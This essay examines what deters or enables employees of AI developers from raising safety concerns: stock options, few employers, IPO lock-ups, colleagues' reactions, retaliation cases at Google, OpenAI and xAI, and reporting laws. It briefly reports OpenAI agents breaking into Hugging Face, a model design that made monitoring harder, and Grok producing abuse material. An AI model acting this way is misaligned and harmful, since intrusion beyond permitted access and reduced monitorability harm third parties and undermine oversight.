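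Call and colleagues examined 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. During the misreporting, these companies granted ordinary employees options over an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at control companies. The average was 2.17% before the misreporting began and 1.67% after it became public. The misreporting companies also differed among themselves, as these averages from a summary by Posner (2016) show.

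| Options as a share of the company's stock | An employee blew the whistle | No employee did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Granted to ordinary staff during the misreporting | 1.37% | 2.44% |
| Held by employees | 3.47% | 6.14% |

One of the study's authors told the Wall Street Journal that "Companies compensate you for not speaking up," which is one reading of the figures. But Call and colleagues could not observe why anyone spoke or kept quiet, and they concede their evidence is "circumstantial". *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, a published response, finds the results intriguing but puzzling in several respects, and calls for research to rule out other explanations.

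If employees with more stock options are less likely to report fraud, the options may not be the cause. A company whose share price is rising on false profits may grant more options because employees want them. Employees who get on well with their managers may both receive more options and be less likely to suspect fraud. Even staff without options have a reason to fear exposure of the fraud. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees*, which used American census data, found that employees of fraudulent companies cumulatively lost about 50% of a year's wages compared with similar workers elsewhere.

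The finding may also not apply well to AI developers. Accounting fraud keeps the share price up by misleading investors, so exposing it almost certainly hurts shareholders. A warning that AI could kill everyone doesn't necessarily hurt them, and some investors may even take it as a sign of how powerful the product is.

Equity could also encourage employees to speak up in some ways. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that people who own part of a company should want to stop abuses before they grow. An employee who can't sell her shares for years would lose a lot if one of her company's models caused a disaster, so she has a financial reason to warn her managers early, but much less reason to warn the newspapers. If that is right, shares may make employees more outspoken inside the company and quieter outside it.

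### Who exposes corporate fraud

Money can also persuade people to speak. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's management or board did. Employees exposed about 17% of these, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, exposed 7%.

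Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. The likely reason is that the government is a major customer for healthcare, and an American law gives people who reveal fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of the money it recovers. Three employees in the study whose cases had been settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

Dyck and colleagues found that companies with fewer layers of management had more employee whistleblowers, but this did not explain the gap. Regulation did not explain it either, since employees in regulated industries in general were no more likely to speak. The rewards did not seem to attract baseless accusations, because healthcare had a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits than other industries.

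They also tested whether employees with valuable stock options monitored the company as investors might and exposed more fraud. Counting these employees among the people with a financial stake in the company did not improve the predictions. The test therefore gave no sign that options encouraged employees to speak, which fits with Call and colleagues' findings but doesn't confirm that options keep people quiet.

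Speaking up hurt most employees' careers. In 82% of the cases in which the whistleblower's name was public, the person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their job change significantly. That is about 14 of 17 people, too few for the exact percentage to mean much. Many moved to another industry, and some to another town. The lawyer of James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, said "he'll never get a job in Corporate America again". These cases include only people who chose to speak, and those who kept quiet may have had even more to lose.

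A reckless but legal plan involves no fraud, so an employee at an AI developer who reports one can't be paid from recovered money. She could face consequences like Bingham's with no prospect of a reward like the healthcare workers'.

### Few employers, references and visas

A researcher who wants to train the largest AI models has only a handful of possible employers, whereas a nurse who falls out with one hospital can usually apply to many others. Suppose the researcher works at one of the five best-known American developers, and each of the other four has a 60% chance of refusing to hire a known critic. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. For a nurse with 20 hospitals in reach and the same odds at each, the chance that all refuse is less than one in 25,000. The developers may not decide independently, because their managers know one another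 and may dislike the same kinds of criticism, and that would make it more likely that all four refuse.

An employee's career prospects also depend on what she criticises. Anthropic hired Leike after he criticised OpenAI, but someone who says that every company should stop training more capable models is criticising all of her possible employers. In a field with a few competing employers, career concerns may therefore do little to discourage complaints about one company but strongly discourage complaints about the race between them.

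References work in a similar way. Recruiters reportedly consult friends and former colleagues, so a researcher can't control who describes her to the next employer. Her former colleagues may disagree about whether she was brave or impossible to work with. A bad description can hurt her chances even if nobody blacklists her, and she may never find out why an application failed.

A work visa could keep even a rich employee quiet, because losing her job might force her to leave the country. In the United States, a skilled worker on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A citizen with savings could spend a year looking for work after a public quarrel with her employer, but a colleague with the same savings and an H-1B visa might have to move her family abroad.

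Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these three pressures affects employees of AI developers, and they don't affect everyone equally. A safety researcher who would be happy at a university or a nonprofit has more places to go than one whose work needs thousands of chips. AIWI's profiles of six named whistleblowers, from AI companies and other technology firms, show how much outcomes vary. Three founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, and one criticised their employer and still works there. Lukasz Krupski won two legal cases after reporting safety problems at Tesla but remains unemployed. AIWI chose these cases because they were well documented, so we can't infer from them how often speaking out ruins a career.

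### Why rich researchers may speak more freely

Top AI researchers are scarce, and many are already rich enough to afford lawyers, a long job search or early retirement. The calculation about Kokotajlo also suggests that richer researchers risk less by speaking, since the same threat can endanger 85% of one family's wealth but only 4% of a richer family's.

Dyck and colleagues found that half of the financial analysts who exposed a fraud were "all-stars" in an industry ranking, compared with 9.8% of the other analysts who covered the same companies. They suggest that successful analysts worry less about retaliation, or that only people with an established reputation are believed. Either explanation could apply to a famous AI researcher. However, the number of analysts was small, and all-stars may just be better at finding fraud.

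Wealth makes it easier both to speak up and to leave. An engineer who never needs to work again can tell her chief executive exactly what she thinks, but she can also resign quietly and avoid the argument.

Idealism could also weaken the independence that her wealth would otherwise give her, because she may plan to give the money away. Suppose she intends to donate $50 million to prevent malaria. The last million would hardly affect her own comfort, but it could protect about as many children as the first. She may therefore be almost as reluctant to lose a million as a much poorer person would be, and she can tell herself that keeping quiet is generous.

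### Anthropic's public listing

Anthropic's listing made thousands of its employees rich on paper, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026), but they can't yet spend most of the $232 billion they hold. A lock-up agreement usually stops employees and early investors from selling for a time after a listing, so that they don't flood the market with shares.

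Anthropic's current and former staff, and its directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At the offer price of $83, those shares were worth about $26 billion. These sales were capped at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). More shares can be sold from four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and a much larger block after the company's annual results. Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring.

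Suppose an employee has $5 million in vested Anthropic shares and $200,000 in savings, and she sells a tenth of the shares at once. Ignoring tax, 87% of her wealth is still locked up, slightly more than Kokotajlo had at stake. But she is in a much safer position than he was, because the lock-up only delays her sales and doesn't let Anthropic cancel her shares if she criticises it. She would lose money only if her criticism lowered the share price. A 5% fall would cost her $225,000, but few employees could move the price of a company that size. For comparison, the price fell by 21% between the first trade and the close of the following day.

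Shares that have not vested are a stronger reason for caution, because the cost of being fired rises with the share price.

*Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (SightsIn Plus, 2026) reports that a staff share sale in early 2026 valued Anthropic at $350 billion. Employees who declined to sell made a lot of money by waiting, but had less money that was safe from bad news about the company. Anthropic later considered requiring ordinary employees to sell on schedules fixed in advance, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Such a rule would have given even optimistic employees safer savings.

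How employees use their money will also affect their willingness to speak. *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays New York Times reporting that many plan to buy family homes and support relatives, and that some are considering donations worth millions. An employee who buys a modest house with cash becomes harder to intimidate, but one who takes on a large mortgage, expecting her remaining shares to vest, may become more dependent on her job.

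According to Pollard, the pledge by Anthropic's co-founders to donate most of their equity was worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. A 10% fall in the share price would reduce the value of the founders' pledge alone by about $11 billion, so an employee who cares about the charities that would benefit has an unselfish reason to hope that nobody alarms investors.

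It is too early to see how the listing has affected what employees say. If they are staying quiet because they can't yet sell their shares, more current employees should criticise the company after the spring, when many can sell. A rise in resignations would be weaker evidence, because rich people also leave to travel, retire or start companies.

Large shareholdings don't silence everyone. Evan Hubinger and other serving researchers publicly endorsed much of Jacob Coxon's warning about two months before the listing, when a scandal could have cost them a great deal. But they had scarce skills and their chief executive was issuing similar warnings, so they probably ran less risk than a junior employee who called for the company to stop.

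### Coxon's unvested shares

Coxon's resignation cost him more. He told Axios that his first Anthropic shares would have vested two months later. Someone who cared mainly about money would have waited for them. The size of his grant is not public, but if it was worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years, with the first shares vesting after six months, he would have received $500,000 in shares by staying another two months.

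The loss also made his warning more credible. Critics of AI companies often dismiss talk of extinction as advertising for a powerful product. Coxon could answer, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". An employee with $10 million of shares may be just as sincere when she gives the same warning, but it is harder for her to prove it.

Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, however, which may have made it easier to give up shares in Anthropic. His OpenAI shares could also have given him a reason to damage a rival, though he criticised both companies. He could criticise OpenAI partly because it had changed its exit agreements two years earlier. Under the old agreements, he could have lost those shares too if he criticised the company.

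## What happens to employees who dissent?

Jacob Coxon gave up shares when he criticised Anthropic, but he didn't have to keep working with his colleagues afterwards. If someone dissents and stays, her manager may doubt her loyalty, she may no longer be invited to important meetings, old friends at work may avoid her, and she may lose her job. Most of the careful research on these consequences comes from psychology laboratories and ordinary workplaces. The evidence from AI developers consists mainly of individual disputes in which the two sides disagree about what happened.

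### Being thought disloyal

People who have gone along with something doubtful often dislike the person who refused. In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (2008), Monin, Sawyer and Marquez gave students a detective exercise in which all the evidence pointed to a Black suspect. Each student then read about another supposed participant, who had either accused the suspect or refused to choose because the task was racist. Students who had just completed the exercise themselves disliked the "rebel" who refused, but those who had only looked on did not.

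The students who had gone along expected the rebel to look down on them, which helped explain their dislike. The resentment disappeared if they had first written about a quality or value important to them. So they apparently resented the rebel for threatening their good opinion of themselves.

If the finding carries over to AI developers, a researcher who refuses to train a model because she thinks it is too dangerous will annoy her own team more than anyone else, because her refusal implies that they are wrong to carry on. Newspaper readers can admire her without feeling accused, since they aren't training the model. But the students were judging a stranger in a short experiment, while the researcher's colleagues may have known and liked her for years.

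Managers also tend to think less of employees who challenge them. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) distinguished challenging voice, which aims to change how an organisation does things, from supportive voice, which aims to protect or improve what it already does. In a study of real managers and two experiments, managers gave lower performance ratings to employees who used challenging voice than to those who used supportive voice, and were less likely to back their ideas. They saw the challengers as less loyal and more threatening, which accounted for much of the difference.

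The study of real managers can't rule out that the challengers were worse at their jobs. The experiments help rule this out, because Burris varied what the employee said and kept the rest the same.

Some safety concerns are easy to express supportively. A researcher can say, "Two more weeks of testing would make this launch a success." But if she thinks the company should cancel the launch, she can't phrase that as support for the plan. Managers who respond as Burris describes will therefore hear much more about small improvements than about whether a project should go ahead.

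### Losing access and influence

A dissenter can keep her title and salary but lose her influence. To have influence at an AI developer, she needs to see the results of unreleased models, get computing power for her experiments, and know about decisions before managers make them. A manager can withdraw any of these without giving a reason. Because the companies also have good reasons to limit who sees their secrets, she may never find out whether she lost access because of her criticism.

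*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with about 25 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The companies had published ethical principles, but these workers had to persuade product teams to follow them, usually with little formal authority. The teams cared most about launch dates. They also worked towards numerical targets, and harm that a product didn't cause is hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the ethics workers relied on.

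Anyone who raised a problem took a personal risk, and the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. An ethics worker can lose most of her influence even if nobody punishes her. Suppose she spends a year earning the trust of a product manager, who then moves to another division. She has to start again with someone who knows her only as the person trying to delay a launch.

Sherwood News describes a similar cycle at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealists to build safeguards and prioritises their work for a time. When executives lose interest, the team's funding shrinks and some members speak out. The company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation. This account is one journalist's summary of several cases and leaves out teams that survived, but it fits what Ali and colleagues heard.

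People whose main job isn't ethics have the same trouble. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 across five continents, including people at nonprofits, contractors and companies outside the technology industry. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military work, surveillance and advertising. Even engineers with scarce skills often lacked the power to get a concern resolved, partly because their position was insecure and the organisation's incentives worked against them.

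Neither study used a random sample, and people with strong ethical concerns were probably more willing to take part, so the results can't be used to estimate how common these problems are. Both studies were also done before the largest fortunes were made at AI developers. Engineers there now have less to fear from unemployment, but their wealth doesn't give them the authority to stop a launch.

### Exclusion by colleagues

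Colleagues can exclude a dissenter quietly, by no longer asking her to lunch, replying late to her messages or falling silent when she joins a conversation. *Is Negative Attention Better Than No Attention?* (O'Reilly, Robinson and colleagues, 2015) compared such treatment with harassment, such as insults. People generally thought that being ignored was less harmful and more socially acceptable than being harassed, and that their employers were less likely to forbid it.

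Being ignored at work is probably more harmful than being harassed. In surveys of employees, it was more strongly linked than harassment to low wellbeing and a weak sense of belonging. At one large organisation, being ignored also predicted who would leave over the next three years, while harassment did not. These are correlations, and unhappy employees may notice slights that others miss or withdraw from their colleagues first.

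At an AI developer, being ignored could be especially hard on a dissenter whose friends, housemates or spouse work there too.

### Dismissal and other retaliation

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), a meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, combined 193 correlations from earlier studies, covering 26 samples and 18,781 people. The whistleblower's circumstances predicted retaliation better than personal characteristics did. Retaliation was more likely when managers gave the whistleblower little support and when she took her complaint outside the organisation.

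The direction of cause is uncertain here too, since employees may take their concerns outside the organization because their managers have already begun to punish them. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also found that most of the factors they examined were more closely related to what people said they would do than to what they did. This is a reason for caution about surveys that ask AI developers' staff how they would respond to a hypothetical danger.

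Reporting a problem inside the company may not be safe either. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research by Kohn and others which found that people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under American federal whistleblower laws. AIWI warns that internal reporting may increase the risk, but the figure doesn't show this, because most whistleblowers report to their own managers first. If 95 out of 100 whistleblowers report internally and five go straight to a regulator, and a fifth of each group suffers retaliation, then 19 of the 20 retaliation cases, or 95%, are internal even though both groups face the same risk.

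Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who now runs a think tank on AI safety, sued the company in California in June 2026 over his firing, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He says that his efforts to put safeguards on the chatbot Grok made him a target for the company's leaders, according to Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). A court has not yet tested these allegations.

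### Does a shared ideal make dissent safer?

In *"It's OK if we say it, but you can't"* (2002), Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson found that people took criticism of their group better from a fellow member than from an outsider, even when the words were the same. Group members assumed that the insider meant the criticism constructively. Employees who believe that everyone around them cares about the mission, as Dario Amodei says Anthropic's employees do, may give a critic among them the same benefit of the doubt.

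But groups can also be harsher on their own members than on outsiders. *The "Black Sheep Effect"* (Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens, 1988) reports that Belgian students rated likeable Belgians above likeable North Africans, but unlikeable Belgians below unlikeable North Africans. A bad member embarrasses the group in a way that an outsider can't. A company's staff may therefore welcome a critic while they see her as a good colleague, but turn on her more sharply than they would on a hostile journalist if they stop seeing her that way.

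In experiments by Monin and his colleagues, students who had thought about something they valued did not resent the rebel. This might suggest that employees who are proud of their mission would take a colleague's refusal calmly, but the students could draw reassurance from any part of their lives. An engineer who takes pride in making AI safe gets no such comfort when a colleague tells him that his work is making it more dangerous, because she is attacking what he is proud of.

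A shared ideal probably makes it safer to argue about how to serve the mission and riskier to argue that the company is betraying it. An employee of an advertising agency who says the work does the world no good may get a shrug, but at an AI developer the same remark implies that colleagues have given years of their lives to a mistake. Nobody has tested this at an AI company, though, and much may depend on what the leaders say. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two Anthropic employees agreed with Coxon. There is no public sign that the company punished them, but their chief executive held similar views.

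### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's cases

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has put together the largest collection of cases from AI and technology companies. It reviewed more than 70 and published 22, of which six concern named people and 16 are anonymous disclosures to journalists. AIWI used only public sources such as news reports, congressional records and the whistleblowers' own accounts. It invited the named people to comment but did not contact the companies.

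All six named people tried internal channels before going outside the company, and in every case the company changed something afterwards. Jack Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking Google to explain its plan for a censored Chinese search engine before he resigned, and Google later dropped the project. Shane Jones raised concerns about violent and sexual images from Microsoft's image generator, and Microsoft updated the product's safety features but kept it on the market.

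The 100% success rate reflects how the cases were selected more than how well whistleblowing works, because a disclosure that achieved nothing is much less likely to leave behind news stories and congressional records. How much the whistleblower contributed is also hard to tell in some cases, as AIWI admits about Daniel Kokotajlo's effect on later laws. Several of the six worked on social media, cars or search, where outsiders can often see the harm more easily than they can see the danger from an unreleased AI model.

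The 16 anonymous disclosures date from March 2025 to February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. People inside OpenAI said that it had cut safety testing of its most important models from months to days and had sometimes tested earlier versions than the ones it released. More than 30 current and former xAI workers reported that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is now far more common than public disclosure. That may be right, but the comparison depends on which cases AIWI chose, and some of the 16 are closer to a leaked document or general unease among staff than to one person's decision to blow the whistle.

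Employees who leak information anonymously may still be identified. According to AIWI's database, OpenAI's security team was using a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks in February 2026. It could read internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and compared them with news articles to work out which employees had seen the leaked information.

Such a search could narrow the suspects to a short list. Suppose an article draws on three documents, and 300 of a company's 4,500 employees have opened each one. If opening one document had nothing to do with opening another, only one or two people would be expected to have opened all three (4,500 × (300/4,500)³ ≈ 1.3). In practice, members of one team read the same files, so the list would be longer, but still short enough for investigators to interview everyone on it. A company has every right to look for someone who is selling its secrets,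 but the same search will also find someone who told a reporter about a skipped safety test.

AIWI is also surveying employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about their concerns, what stops them from speaking and how their companies respond. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The core questions take five minutes, and respondents don't have to say where they work. AIWI promises a report, but no results appear to be public. The respondents will be people who chose to answer a whistleblowing organisation's questionnaire, and they may have more complaints than their colleagues. Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI has to rely on indirect checks, such as trivia questions about the industry, to tell real employees from impostors.

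### Timnit Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, including bias and energy use. Her manager approved it, according to AIWI, but executives then told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names.

Gebru asked Google to tell her who had objected and why, and said she would work out a date to leave if it didn't. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, criticising Google's record on diversity and telling colleagues to stop putting effort into diversity. In December 2020 Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and cited the message as conduct unfit for a manager. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her.

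Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that the paper was submitted a day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored research on how to make models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google had often approved papers at equally short notice. Whether she resigned depends partly on how one reads her email. She had proposed discussing a date for her departure, but Google clearly chose to end her employment at once.

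Two months later Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, who had been searching her own emails for evidence that the company had mistreated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential documents out of the company. Thousands of people signed a letter in support of Gebru, members of Congress asked questions, and Google reorganised its work on responsible AI. AIWI attributes the reorganisation to Gebru's case. It may have been an improvement, but it also meant that the team lost both founders and much of its independence.

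### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him in April 2024. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to stop spies, especially Chinese ones, from stealing its models and methods. He shared the memo with members of the board after a serious security incident. In his account, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*, the personnel department gave him an official warning and called his worries about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. Before firing him, OpenAI questioned him about his views on safety, his conduct when the board fired Altman, and his team's loyalty to the company.

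OpenAI's main official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. Six months earlier, he had shared a document of ideas about future safety work with outside researchers. He says he had removed the sensitive parts and that such sharing was normal. He also says somebody at OpenAI told him the security memo was why he was being fired instead of warned. Mowshowitz concluded that, if this was true, OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner for whistleblowing, and noted in June 2024 that he had seen no denial.

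OpenAI told the New York Times the following month that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. Both sides agree that he shared a document outside the company, but they disagree about whether OpenAI would have fired him for it if he had never written to the board, and no one outside the company can check.

### The dismissals of October 2026

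OpenAI dismissed three more safety employees in the autumn of 2026. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had helped investigate how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and examined the incident at OpenAI's invitation. Jasmine Wang helped run a programme that sets out the evidence for a model's safety. The press reported the dismissals on 1 October, and a week later the three published their letter to OpenAI's safety overseers.

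Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Nobody gave him details or anything in writing. A security guard took his badge and walked him out, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni gave a similar account in posts on X, which NPR reported. He said he was told in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

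Wang says the company objected to her opening an executive's email. She had access to the inbox because she had helped the executive with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it wasn't removed, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. Korbak and colleagues write that she clicked on a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. They also deny giving The Information the material for an article about a design that made OpenAI's newest model harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their own efforts to get rival companies to agree on limits to such designs.

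OpenAI says that an investigation found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that each researcher had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not published the details, so outsiders can examine only the researchers' side in any depth. The company may want to protect its secrets or the employees' privacy, or to avoid making claims it would have to prove in court.

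The main factual dispute is about what the rules were. OpenAI says its policies are clear. The three say there had never been an investigation like the one into Hugging Face, and the company was writing its policies as the work went on. They say Balesni removed sensitive details before he shared anything, kept his managers informed and believed that senior people supported him. OpenAI's case is strong if written rules from that summer plainly forbade what they did, but weak if the rules came later or contradicted what managers had told them.

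An employee who really broke a rule may still have been fired in retaliation. A company might have 20 outspoken critics and 1,000 other employees, with half of each group having at some time shared a document carelessly. If it investigated all 20 critics but only 20 of the others, and fired everyone it found had broken the rule, it would fire ten people from each group. That is 50% of the critics and 1% of everyone else. To tell enforcement from retaliation, we would need to know how the company treated people who did the same thing but had never criticised it. Gebru's colleagues made this kind of comparison when they pointed to other papers submitted late. Only OpenAI has the records needed to make it for Aschenbrenner and the three researchers.

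### Did the dismissals frighten others?

A chilling effect occurs when punishing one person makes others afraid to do something legitimate. Wang warned OpenAI's remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next", NPR reports. She and her co-authors say that former colleagues are already afraid. Their account is second-hand because they had left the company by then, and they wanted OpenAI to reconsider how it had treated them. But their former colleagues may have told them things privately that nobody would tell a reporter.

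OpenAI answered with a memo from an unnamed research leader, who wrote that the company did not fire people for raising concerns. The memo also said the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside auditors at the company. Such a statement can reassure employees, but those who fear losing their jobs will probably pay more attention to what happened to Korbak.

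Fear could spread even if OpenAI's decision was entirely justified, because the staff don't know what the three did wrong. Researchers who know only that a colleague lost his job over something he told METR may stop answering METR's calls, or avoid discussing test results as well as model design. If they knew that the design was off limits but the results were not, they could discuss the results freely. The fear would mostly affect informal conversations that outside evaluators need and the public never sees, and would do little to reduce open letters or posts on X.

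No one has measured the effect directly. OpenAI could look for it by comparing how often staff raised safety concerns or contacted outside evaluators in the months before and after October. A fall would be hard to interpret, since the Hugging Face investigation was winding down anyway. An anonymous survey of staff about what they had recently decided not to say, and why, would be more useful.

### Reporting policies and the law

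In October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. That version was three pages long, and a new one, published by January 2026, has 13. The new policy treats AI safety as a separate category of concern, with examples such as unsafe outputs or breaches of the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities. The company promises to acknowledge a report within two working days and give an update within 30. It also promises to check on the person again 30 to 45 days after closing a case of retaliation, discrimination or harassment.

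AIWI, which had reviewed the old policy, judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The new policy still gives employees no way to appeal the outcome, and AIWI could not tell how independent the compliance team is from the company's lawyers and executives. Employees may also be unable to enforce the promise not to retaliate, because American employment contracts usually let a company dismiss people for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid.

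Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 version, it promised an anonymous way to report breaches, protection from retaliation and a route to the board if the complaint concerned the official in charge. It also said that it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, so an employee who thinks it should pause disagrees with the company but has no breach to report. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies.

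California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and they can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

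If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That helps with the problem of selective punishment, because the company holds the records. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their directors every quarter. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy does not explicitly promise the monthly updates or the quarterly briefings, though the company may provide them in practice.

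The protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models, or a salesperson who overhears something alarming, may have to rely on older laws that mainly protect reports of illegal conduct, and a reckless plan can be legal. AIWI points out that under a Supreme Court ruling, the main federal law on securities whistleblowers does not protect people who report only inside their company. As of January 2026, Congress had not passed a proposed law specifically for AI whistleblowers.

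The three researchers dismissed in October worked on safety, so SB 53 probably covers them. But METR is a private nonprofit, so it is not on the act's list of people to whom employees can safely report. If OpenAI fired Korbak for how he talked to METR, the act may not help him unless he had also reported a danger to a manager or an official. The closest working relationships between companies and their outside evaluators therefore depend on the companies' goodwill. When OpenAI released people from their exit agreements in 2024, Jacob Hilton, a former researcher there, gave the company credit but said that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

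Courts can deal with dismissals, pay cuts and demotions because each leaves a dated record. Loss of access is harder to prove as retaliation, since a judge would have to decide whether a manager left a researcher out of a meeting because of her complaint or for lack of space. No law can make colleagues trust or socialize with someone they think is disloyal. A reporting channel can make matters worse if the researcher's team learns that she used it.

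Anonymity protects an employee only until somebody guesses who she is, which may take just an afternoon on a team of six with one known critic. The informal consequences of dissent also take time to appear. Within seven weeks of closing a retaliation case, OpenAI checks on the person who complained, but she may not discover that she has lost influence until the company starts work on its next model and chooses somebody else to test it.

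## When do employees acting together change what leaders do?

A company can leave one critic out of its meetings or dismiss her without much disruption, but it can't easily do that to several hundred researchers at once. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, points out that a company can easily replace two protesting workers but would struggle to replace 2,000. Staff of AI developers have acted together several times since 2018. They did best when their leaders had a lot to lose by refusing or very little to lose by agreeing. The number of people who signed seems to have mattered less.

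### Scarce skills and a shared outlook

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reviewed campaigns by AI researchers between 2013 and 2019 and concluded that the successful ones worked because employers badly needed a small number of skilled people and those people largely agreed with one another.

Researchers have bargaining power because their skills are scarce. Bargaining power is the ability to harm the other side if there is no agreement, and to avoid or withstand harm to oneself. If the 40 engineers who know how to train a company's next model stop work, the company may fall months behind its rivals. The engineers would lose some pay, but those rivals would probably hire them.

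People with no work to withhold have much less leverage. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) describes how more than 600 people laid off by the software company Oracle signed a letter asking for better severance pay. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters. They sent those too, but nothing changed.

The type of business also matters. Belfield argues that Google is more exposed to public opinion than Palantir, a data company, because Google depends on ordinary users while Palantir depends on a few large clients. OpenAI may become less exposed as it sells more to businesses, although many people still use ChatGPT directly.

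Belfield's second cause is a shared outlook. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who agree on how their subject works and on what governments should do about it. Nuclear scientists and strategists formed one before the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. These communities have the most influence when an issue is new and confusing, when they can reach decision-makers, and when they are more united than their opponents. In the 2010s, AI researchers went to the same few conferences and read the same papers, so they could organise quickly.

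Belfield was unsure whether either advantage would last. Universities were training more researchers, but demand for them might grow just as fast. Newcomers might share less of the old culture, or they might care more about ethics because they had studied it. So far, demand for the best researchers has grown at least as fast as supply, as their pay shows. But some researchers expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI does more of the research, in which case it may be greatest now.

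Employees' willingness to leave is part of their leverage. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, accepts Belfield's account of AI workers' power but notes signs that these workers have resisted less in recent years, even as their companies have taken on more military work.

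### How technology workers organise

Abdalla searched American newspapers for political and workplace action by staff at Google and Microsoft and found 153 cases between the late 1980s and March 2025. Anonymous leaks made up 22% of them, and petitions and other quiet internal protests another 22%. Lawsuits came next, with 16%. The most common cause was pay, benefits and employment status. Opposition to war and to work for Israel accounted for 14%.

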